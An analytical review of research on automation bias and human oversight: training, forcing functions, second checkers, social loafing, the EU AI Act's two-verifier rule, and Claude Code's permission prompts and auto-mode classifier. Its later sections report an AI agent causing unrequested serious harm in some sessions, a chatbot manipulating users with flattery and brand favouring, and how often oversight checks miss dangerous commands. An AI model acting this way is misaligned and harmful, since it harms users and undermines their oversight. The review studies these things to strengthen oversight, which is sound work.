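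The evidence that the training worked is weaker than Skitka's statistics suggest. She reports an F value of 12.80, which would be very strong evidence (F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them). But if each kind of training went to 32 crews, her averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 4. Crews given the fullest training still did about three standard errors better than those given normal training, so it probably helped. They did only about 1.5 standard errors better than crews ordered to verify, although Skitka reports that difference as significant too. The order may have had a modest effect that the experiment could not detect.

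A plausible reason the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors is that a wrong directive gives people an occasion to use what they have learned. They see a message, remember that such messages can be wrong, and look at the gauge. When the aid misses an event, there is no message to prompt a check, so they have to keep watching while they do everything else, and knowing about omission errors does not give them more attention for that.

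The "Verify" prompt had the same limitation because it appeared only when the aid announced something. It also appeared with every directive, right or wrong, so it could not help students choose which ones to check. In Skitka's earlier experiment, the aid gave nearly 15 correct directives for every wrong one. At that ratio, students who obeyed the prompt would usually find nothing wrong, like people responding to frequent false alarms.

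Repetition and bad timing can weaken reminders further. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people got used to repeated warnings, though more slowly when the warnings changed in appearance. It also cites a brain-imaging study in which people were much more likely to disregard messages that interrupted their main task than messages that arrived at a quieter moment.

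### Could the remedies have affected one another?

Skitka's experiment had twelve combinations of crew size, training and prompt, with only eight crews in each. Her analysis also included the order of the flights, which divided the crews into 24 groups of four. With groups this small, the experiment was very unlikely to detect an interaction.

For example, suppose the fullest training prevented 1.9 commission errors per crew without the prompt but only 0.6 with it. The average benefit would be the 1.25 errors that Skitka found, but the difference between the two effects would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. The prompt could therefore have removed two-thirds of the training's benefit, or greatly increased it, without producing a significant interaction.

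Research on misinformation gives some reason to think that training and reminders can work better together. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 7,286 participants in total, that tested a short training in how emotional manipulation works. The training made people better at recognising the manipulation, but they became better at telling true from false only if they were also prompted to think about accuracy. The prompt may have given them a reason to use a skill they had learned in the training. It isn't clear that the same would happen with a cockpit aid, where other tasks would compete with the prompt for the pilot's attention.

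### Checking more without deciding better

People may take a system's failures more seriously if they experience them than if they only hear about them. Process-control experiments, including one by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), therefore exposed trainees to failures of the automated aid. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that trainees who had experienced failures later relied on the aid less and checked it more.

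People who check more may still accept wrong advice. They may look in the wrong place, or look at the contradictory evidence and follow the advice anyway, as Parasuraman and Manzey described. Researchers testing failure training therefore have to count wrong decisions as well as checks.

Kupfer and colleagues counted both in their own experiment, which used written instructions instead of exposure to failures. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard, and then to do the same for another job. In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise the applicant's academic title.

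One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that such systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third read that European data protection law made participants responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
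| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Right applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People who had been warned opened nearly twice as many detailed pages as the basic group for the first job and spent twice as long on the interview transcripts for the second. Both differences were significant, but the warned group did not choose significantly better applicants for either job.

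People seem to have spent part of the extra effort on transcripts of applicants' answers to a chatbot's personality questions, although the dashboard's errors were visible only on the pages about each applicant's background. People who opened more background pages tended to choose better applicants (the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.49), while the correlations for transcripts were weaker. Telling people where this dashboard tends to fail, rather than warning them to check everything, might have used the same effort better.

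The warning also made people more satisfied with decisions that were no better. This side effect is worth measuring because staff may tell a manager that the training helped when it didn't. The task left little room for improvement, since people given basic instructions already chose, on average, more than four of the five right applicants. The warning might help more with a harder task.

Telling people that they were responsible did not significantly change their checking or their choices, although they reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues contrast this with an earlier flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance reduced automation bias. They suggest that people in experiments may already expect someone to evaluate them, and that responsibility for how a decision is made may work better than responsibility for its outcome.

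Another proposal is to plant errors in the system and tell people when they miss one. If an AI is wrong in 1 case in 100 and the designer plants errors in another 4, a check is five times as likely to find an error. But the AI then seems to be right 95% of the time instead of 99%, so people may start to reject its correct answers. Bainbridge warned against artificial failures for this reason. Immediate feedback would tell people which errors were planted, but it is uncertain whether they would adjust their opinion of the AI accordingly.

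### Doctors who had learned to question AI

Longer training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described the plan for a trial in Pakistan with doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

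The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

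Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given faulty recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference across all six cases was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

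The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training does not protect doctors well enough against errors this frequent. But every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much it helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. The comparison also mixes the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, because one group received right answers on the same three cases where the other received wrong ones. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

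The same researchers then added reminders in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three cases. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and the other was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families.

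Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small or substantial. This result does not show that the cues recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because the two trials used different doctors and AI models, and the later one had no group with error-free advice.

The cues could also have affected each other, but the trial cannot show whether they did because no doctor saw only one of them. A high benchmark score might make doctors trust ChatGPT more and pay less attention to an amber light. Or it might help them see that a red light is unusual and worth investigating. The traffic light may also have produced the whole benefit on its own. Testing these possibilities would require two more groups of doctors, one for each cue alone.

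The traffic light differs from Skitka's "Verify" prompt because it varies from case to case and can direct a doctor's effort to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. How well this works depends on whether the three models detect ChatGPT's errors. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, but when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar data may make the same one and show a green light. The doctor may then check less than she would without any cue.

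### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Training relies on people remembering it when they need it. A cognitive forcing function intervenes during the decision itself. Doctors used such methods before AI, for example by pausing before a diagnosis or explicitly ruling out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice in three ways:

- People had to decide first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
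- People had to wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

People who decide first have an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. Making people wait for the AI's answer gives them time to form their own, but doesn't require them to. Having people ask for advice is a lighter form of forcing, based on the idea that they will think more about an explanation they have requested. Waiting takes a lot of time when there are many cases, since 30 seconds on each of 1,000 cases adds up to more than eight hours.

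Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, people had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting ingredient that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with a statement of its confidence. The forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations. Each person used two designs.

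| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient. But people in the forcing designs still did far worse than people who had no AI, and the three designs did not differ significantly. Deciding first therefore does not guarantee that people will keep a right answer. People in Chen and colleagues' meal-planning experiment also answered first, yet they often gave up right answers for wrong suggestions.

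Forcing did not improve results over all meals, so it must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues do not report accuracy for those cases, but if a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, their averages imply that people found the right ingredient 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. The difference is too small to be certain of. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe forcing as reducing reliance on both correct and wrong predictions.

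If these rates held for other AI systems, forcing people to judge first would add 19 right answers for every 100 wrong suggestions and lose 5 for every 100 right ones. It would increase the number of right answers only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right on 950 of 1,000 meals, it would gain about 10 right answers and lose about 48. It might still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could easily be true in a hospital but probably not in meal planning.

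The experiment tested forcing only in combination with explanations, so it cannot show whether forcing made people read the explanations more carefully or simply rely more on their own judgement. If they relied more on their own judgement, forcing should work about as well without the explanations, and the designer could leave them out. A group that had forcing without explanations would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

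### Who benefits, and who dislikes it

Buçinca and colleagues used four questions to measure people's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both choices right from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition, a statistically significant increase. Among people with a low need, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

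It is plausible that people who enjoy thinking benefited more, but this depends on which outcome one counts. On one outcome, their improvement was six percentage points larger than the other group's. The published standard errors suggest that this gap is only about 1.5 times its own standard error, which is not enough to establish a difference. On the choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

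In a hospital, forced first judgements may give the most help to staff who already question the AI and the least to those who rely on it too much. If so, a trial with keen volunteers would overstate the benefit for other staff.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people tended to do better when the AI's suggestion was wrong if they were using designs they liked and trusted less. This correlation may arise partly because people who trusted the AI more probably also followed more of its wrong suggestions. The average preference for the forcing designs (3.62 on a five-point scale) was not significantly lower than for the ordinary designs (3.78), and people rated the forcing designs as more complex but no more difficult. Designers should still expect some resistance. If users can switch a precaution off, or click through it without thinking, a benefit seen in a 15-minute experiment may not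 last.

### When forcing does not help

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

The results may differ from those of the meal experiment because forcing can protect only the right answers people are able to find. On meals where the AI was wrong, people with forcing found the right ingredient a little over half as often as people without AI. At that rate, people who could judge only 20% of difficult cases correctly on their own would get about 11% right with forcing when the AI was wrong. Violence is much harder to predict than carbohydrate, so people forced to make a first judgement may have had few right answers to protect. This explanation needs testing, ideally in a study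 that also measures how well people judge the same patients without AI.

Forcing people to respond may also add nothing to a good warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that monitors a chatbot and warns people about manipulative behaviour, such as flattery or favouring a brand. In their study, 150 people in five groups planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them. Some people received warnings during the conversation, while others learned about the manipulative techniques beforehand. Each approach had a version that only invited people to reflect and one that required a response.

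Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Those who received a warning at the time but did not have to respond to it followed 53.7%. Those who also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. The briefing beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance in either version.

The required response may have weakened the warning by making people focus on writing an answer instead of on the choice. But with about 30 people in each group, it may equally have made no difference or even helped slightly. The experiment does not support adding the extra work of a required response to a design.

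People seldom reported the manipulation, even when the warnings changed their choices. Overall, 80% never flagged a manipulative message. Someone who counted only reports would have concluded that the warnings failed. Kupfer and colleagues' warning, by contrast, led to more visible checking but no better decisions.

### What happens to the other cases

Forcing people to make a first judgement takes time and can make them reject good advice, so a designer may want to do it only where it is most likely to help. But people might then check the remaining cases less, either because they have spent their effort elsewhere or because they take the absence of a forced judgement as a sign that the AI's advice is sound. Alternatively, the forced judgements might make them more suspicious of the AI in every case.

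Collins, Chen and colleagues found a change of the second kind in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024). They gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. People could click a button to see an AI's answer. One group also faced a friction, an extra step that makes the AI slightly harder to use. It appeared on topics where they had beaten the AI's average score in a five-question quiz. A message showed them both scores and asked whether they really wanted to see the AI's answer, which took a second click.

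Of the 53 people in this group, 49 faced the friction in mathematics, 42 in foreign policy and 12 in computer science. Nobody faced it in biology, yet the group asked for the AI's answers significantly less often on all four topics. Their accuracy did not change significantly.

Collins and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who repeatedly read that the AI had done worse than they had may have assumed that it was weak at biology too, and their estimates of its accuracy did fall on every topic. The messages may also have made people more confident in themselves. Both explanations depend on the scores in the messages, so the effect of an extra click without scores might not spread to other topics.

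The scores could mislead people, because five questions are too few to measure someone's knowledge. Suppose an AI gets 70% of mathematics questions right and a person gets 60%. She has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four of the five quiz questions right. If she did, the message would tell her that she is better than the AI, and she might use it less both in mathematics, where she needs it, and in biology.

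People who ask an AI for fewer answers may not check those answers more carefully. Collins and colleagues did not measure how closely people examined the answers they requested, or what they would have answered without the AI. Their experiment therefore shows that a precaution on some topics can change behaviour on others, but not whether people took more care there.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions, 200 of them difficult, and gets 20 of the difficult ones and 20 of the others wrong. Without forcing, a person catches 40% of the errors in each group. The designer then makes her decide first on the difficult questions, and she catches 70% of the errors there. For simplicity, assume that forcing doesn't make her reject any right answers there.

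| | Errors missed, difficult questions | Errors missed, other questions | Right answers wrongly rejected | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forcing | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Forcing, same care elsewhere | 6 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Forcing, less care elsewhere (20% caught) | 6 | 16 | 0 | 22 |
| Forcing, more care elsewhere (50% caught) | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Forcing, more care but also more distrust elsewhere | 6 | 10 | 8 | 24 |

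Forcing loses some of its benefit if she takes less care on the other questions, and all of it if she catches fewer than 10% of the errors there. General distrust can also cancel the whole benefit, as in the last row, where she catches half of the errors on the other questions but rejects 1% of the 780 right answers there. A trial of selective forcing should therefore include questions without forcing, some with right advice and some with wrong, and compare people's answers to these with those of a group that never experiences forcing.

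## Adding a second checker, human or automatic

Training, reminders and forced judgements are all meant to make one person more careful. A designer can also add a second checker, either a colleague who looks at the same cases or a program that screens them. This may not help. Skitka's two-person crews did not make significantly fewer errors than students flying alone.

A second checker can add less than the product rule predicts if both checkers tend to miss the same cases. Each may also make less effort because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. A remedy for loafing may do nothing about the first problem, because people who try harder may still miss the same hard cases.

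### Two people watching one system

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) tested whether a second person improves the monitoring of an automated system. In two experiments, participants cross-checked the automation while doing other tasks. Some worked alone and others had a partner who checked the same system. Some of those with partners understood that only the team's performance would count, while others expected feedback on their own performance afterwards.

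Participants who had a partner and expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. When Cymek combined what the two partners had found, they still found no more failures than one person working alone. Participants who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did.

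Loafing on this scale should not by itself cancel the benefit of a second person. If someone working alone finds 80% of failures, two partners who each find a quarter fewer will find 60% each, and 84% between them if their misses are unrelated. On the same assumptions, the pair does worse than one person only if that person would have found more than about 89% alone. Unless Cymek's lone participants found that many, probably either the partners also tended to miss the same failures or the pairs had a small advantage that the experiments could not detect.

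Adding a second person helped when people were told what they had missed, but made no measurable difference without that feedback. Feedback is easy to promise in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows about every failure, but a control room manager can give it only if someone eventually discovers the failure.

### Checking after a robot

A person often checks work that a machine has already inspected. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues (2023) asked 42 students to find cracks, scratches and soldering faults in pictures of circuit boards. The researchers blurred the pictures and had students uncover each part with the mouse, so they could record how much of each board the students looked at and for how long.

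One group inspected the boards alone, while the other believed that an industrial robot arm had already inspected them and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. Everyone inspected the same 320 pictures, which contained 96 defects, in about 90 minutes. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 pictures but missed five of the 24 in the last 80.

Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while students working after the robot found 3.30. Yet in the pictures before the robot's first miss, the two groups did not differ significantly in the area they uncovered or the time they took. Both groups reported working hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered.

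The statistical evidence is modest, because the reported p value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The experiment also cannot show that the cause was social. The robot had been right for three-quarters of the session, so the students had good reason to rely on its silence, and the red marks may have drawn their attention away from the rest of the board. A third group with the same marks but no mention of a robot partner would help separate these explanations.

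The robot and a student together still found far more of the defects than a student alone. Students working alone found about 80% of them. The robot found 91 of the 96, and the students who followed it found another 3.30 on average, which makes about 98% if they left the robot's correct marks in place. If they had searched as well as the lone students, the total would have been about 99%. Their lower attention therefore more than doubled the number of defects that both missed, from 0.77 to 1.70, but it cancelled only a small part of the robot's benefit.

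Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no mistakes checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

Other experiments have not found a loss of performance. In *Social Loafing with Robots*, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. People reported making the least effort when they shared the task with the robot, but they filled just as many bags and made no more mistakes. Filling bags produces a visible result, so inattention may be harder to hide than when searching for defects. *Idle Minds*, a series of experiments on human-AI teams, found that the effect on loafing varied.

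### When a partner makes people work harder

Social compensation, the opposite of loafing, means working harder because one expects a partner to do badly and cares about the joint result. Kipling Williams and Steven Karau demonstrated it in 1991 in experiments where students listed ideas. If the task seemed important, students who expected little from their partner produced more ideas than students working for an individual score.

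According to Cymek and colleagues, Karau and Williams later reviewed the research on loafing and found more of it when nobody could evaluate individual contributions, when the task seemed unimportant, when the partner performed well and when the partners' contributions duplicated each other. Someone who double-checks a reliable machine works under almost exactly these conditions. A second reader who knows that the first is a struggling trainee is in a different position and may well read more carefully than usual.

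These changes in effort can be sensible. Suppose a second checker normally finds 80% of the errors that the first has missed:

| First checker | Second checker's response | Errors missed by both, at normal effort | Errors missed by both, after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 40% | Works harder and finds 90% | 8% | 4% |
| Misses 5% | Eases off and finds 60% | 1% | 2% |

The second checker has shifted effort to the cases where errors are common. But people can compensate only for a weakness they know about. If a system is excellent on most cases and poor on one rare kind, its overall record encourages people to check the rare kind less carefully too.

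A partner's presence can also help, because people often do simple, well-practised tasks better when someone else is there. Cymek and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's presence had the same effect. People may also compete when everyone can see who contributed what, which is another reason to record each checker's findings separately.

### Why more guards might mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear plants in the United States. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards would not necessarily make the plants safer. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), he warned that redundancy, the use of spare parts or people in case others fail, can increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

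An added component may disable the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy* reproduces Sagan's example of an aircraft on which a failing engine has a 40% chance of destroying all the others. If each engine fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and the plane can fly on any one of them, a plane with one engine will crash about 10 times in 10,000 flights. Two engines reduce this to 8 crashes, but three increase it to 12. A guard who helps thieves can do similar damage. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

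Sagan also described loafing, which he called social shirking. Engineers usually calculate redundancy for parts that are unaware of one another, but people know they have a backup. In his model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody knew how strong this effect was. He compared Sagan's model with versions in which each added guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by a fixed percentage of its current level. The table gives the effectiveness of the whole force, assuming guards fail independently.

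| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's harsh assumption, the second guard improves security, which starts to fall only with the third. Bunn thought the other versions more plausible, since many sites employ large numbers of guards without any evident collapse in security. He added that more guards could make each one more effective. Some guards at nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack they could not defeat, so a larger force might persuade them to stay. It would also let sites require two people for critical tasks.

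In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's concerns. Failures that disabled several guards together could make a larger force less secure. Shirking wasted resources and made those failures worse. The simulation is built on Sagan's assumptions, so it is not evidence of how real guards behave.

Sagan also argued that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup, citing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Managers at Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, at first supported postponing the launch because cold weather might impair a rubber seal. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second seal, but the cold impaired both seals. Other accounts of the decision put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's rules for accepting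 risk.

### Two people for every biometric match

EU law requires a second human checker for remote biometric identification systems, a kind of AI that identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the part of the EU's AI Act on human oversight, organisations may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

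The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The second check may therefore be missing in some settings where a false match could lead to an arrest. The rule is also not yet in force. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for this group of systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

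The Act requires two people to verify separately, but their errors may not be independent. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. According to the recital, automatic log entries could be enough to record the two verifications. An organisation could therefore log two verifications by colleagues who sat together, looked at the same pair of photographs and saw the same high match score.

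Suppose a system has matched the wrong person, and a verifier wrongly confirms 30% of such matches. The number of false matches that lead to action depends on how the two verifiers work:

| Arrangement | Acted on, of 100 false matches |
|---|---|
| One verifier | 30 |
| Two verifiers whose errors are unrelated | 9 |
| Two who judge the same photographs without seeing each other's answers | 18 |
| Two, where the second sees that the first has confirmed | 24 |

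The third row assumes that 20 of the 100 false matches are close lookalikes, and that each verifier confirms 90% of the lookalikes and 15% of the rest. The fourth row assumes that the second verifier goes along with 80% of the first one's mistakes. Hiding the first verifier's answer from the second removes the pressure to agree, but two careful people may still confuse the same lookalikes.

To reduce that shared error, the second verifier needs different evidence, such as other photographs or information about where the person was at the time. The software could also show the camera image beside several similar faces without marking which one it chose, so that the verifier has to look for a match rather than approve a suggestion. Each verifier should record an answer before seeing the match score or the other's answer.

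Independent verifiers would also stop more correct matches. If each confirms 90% of correct matches, two with unrelated errors will both confirm only 81%. The organisation has to decide in advance what happens when they disagree. If it lets them discuss the case until they agree, it should keep their original answers, because those are the only record of how often the second person caught an error.

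Individual records could also reduce loafing. Article 12 of the AI Act requires the system's logs to identify who verified each result. An organisation could use these logs to give each verifier feedback on matches that were planted or later disproved. This would resemble what restored the team advantage in Cymek's experiments. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the trials with AI-trained doctors suggest that awareness alone is weak protection.

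### Permission prompts and an automatic check

Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before many of these commands, and the user approves or rejects each one. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews the commands instead and blocks those it judges dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate, like doctors' high override rates, does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but they may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

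To see how people respond to commands known to be dangerous, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what was being evaluated. They worked in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. The research company recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic tested the automatic check on the same commands.

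The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same.

Habit is a likely reason for the decline, since the testers had learned from every earlier prompt that approval was safe. But if those who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, part of the decline would have appeared even without any change in their behavior during the session.

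### What the person adds

Anthropic published how often the testers and the automatic check disagreed, which is enough to complete the table:

| | Automatic check blocked | Automatic check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command went ahead only when both the person and the automatic check approved it, the two together would stop 943 commands. Adding the person to the automatic check would therefore raise detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, while adding the automatic check to the person would raise it from 13.6% to 89.6%. How useful a check looks can depend on whether a company introduces it first or second.

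If the testers and the automatic check had failed independently, the product rule predicts about 100 joint misses (86.4% of 11.0% of 1,053), but there were 110. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, less than half of the 16 or so expected under independence. They rejected 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to recognise too.

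If each command counts as a separate observation, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 such studies. The evidence would be weaker if many testers saw the same few commands. Either way, most of the joint misses come from the testers' low overall detection rate, and dependence accounts for only about ten of them.

The study has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in showing that the automatic check was better. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a destructive command, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The study also counted only dangerous commands, not needless refusals, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

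The testers also did not work alongside the automatic check, so the study could not measure how they would adapt to it. People who know that a classifier reviews every command might read the prompts even less carefully. This would hardly matter for testers like these, because if they stopped reading altogether, the pair would lose only the six commands that they alone had caught. The loss would be much larger for a careful reviewer. Someone who could catch half of the 116 commands that the check missed would raise detection to about 94.5%, but all of that gain would disappear if she began to rely on the check.

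Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. An AI model graded them and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and users who chose auto mode may have given Claude different work.

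### How users loosened the prompts

Many users had already weakened the human check before Anthropic replaced it. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission, which lets certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had permissions nearly as broad. The share of users with standing permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

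Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned prompts off or told the program not to ask again about a particular kind of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions and users rejected 13.6% of them when prompted, having prompts off in a quarter of sessions would lower the overall rejection rate to about 10%, and instructions not to ask again would lower it further.

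Standing permission for a single harmless command is a reasonable way to keep prompts rare enough to deserve attention, but a broader permission also removes prompts that matter. Frequent prompts therefore weakened the human check in two ways, because people read them less carefully and changed their settings to see fewer of them. A laboratory study in which nobody can change the settings will miss the second effect.

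These permissions could also have weakened the new check. Commands covered by the broad ones would never have reached the classifier, so auto mode sets those permissions aside. A designer who adds a second checker should look for similar workarounds that people adopted for the first, such as a shared password or a form that staff sign in advance.

### Why high-stakes changes still get a human review

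Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also warns that the automatic check is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of such systems.

The advice is consistent with the experiment, which measured how people respond to one prompt among many, not what they can find when they examine a single change closely. The automatic check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. That may be tolerable when a mistake wastes an hour's work, but not when it could delete a company's customer records.

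Programmers also have more time to review each prompt carefully when there are few to review. Suppose a programmer faces 200 prompts a day, of which four concern live systems. At three minutes each, reviewing all 200 would take ten hours, while reviewing the four would take 12 minutes. An automatic check that handles the other 196 could give her time to review the four well, and might spare her the long run of safe prompts that seems to have dulled the testers' attention. But she might also assume the four are safe because the classifier let them through. Asking her to record her decision before she learns the classifier's would guard against that, and would show how many dangerous changes each catches that the other misses.

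## Driver monitoring and how drivers adapt to protection

A programmer who assumes that a command is safe because a classifier let it through loses some of the protection that the classifier provides. Researchers have argued about this kind of behavioural adaptation for half a century, mostly using drivers as their example. A driver with better brakes can keep her old speed and stop sooner, or drive faster and stop in the old distance. She can also use the extra safety to drive more comfortably or to read her messages.

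### How much protection do drivers give back?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had offset almost all of the benefit of legally required safety devices by changing how they drove. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, but he found that the rules had not reduced deaths. His data over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but had led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

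The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. He argued that people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. In Peltzman's argument, the offset can vary from one device to another, depending on what drivers gain by taking more risk. If Wilde is right, no device lowers the accident rate for long unless it also changes the level of risk people accept.

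By a common rule of thumb, road deaths rise with roughly the fourth power of average speed. If so, drivers could fully offset a protection of the size Peltzman considered by going about 5% faster, for example 63 mph instead of 60. As in the break-even calculation for checking, a small change in behaviour can cancel a modest precaution.

Later evidence counts against a full offset, at least for seat belts. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American states as they made belts compulsory and found that deaths fell, though by less than the government's estimates implied. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers had become more dangerous to people outside the car. Wilde's theory is harder to test because nobody can measure the accepted level of risk separately, so whenever accidents fall, a defender can say that people have become less willing to take risks.

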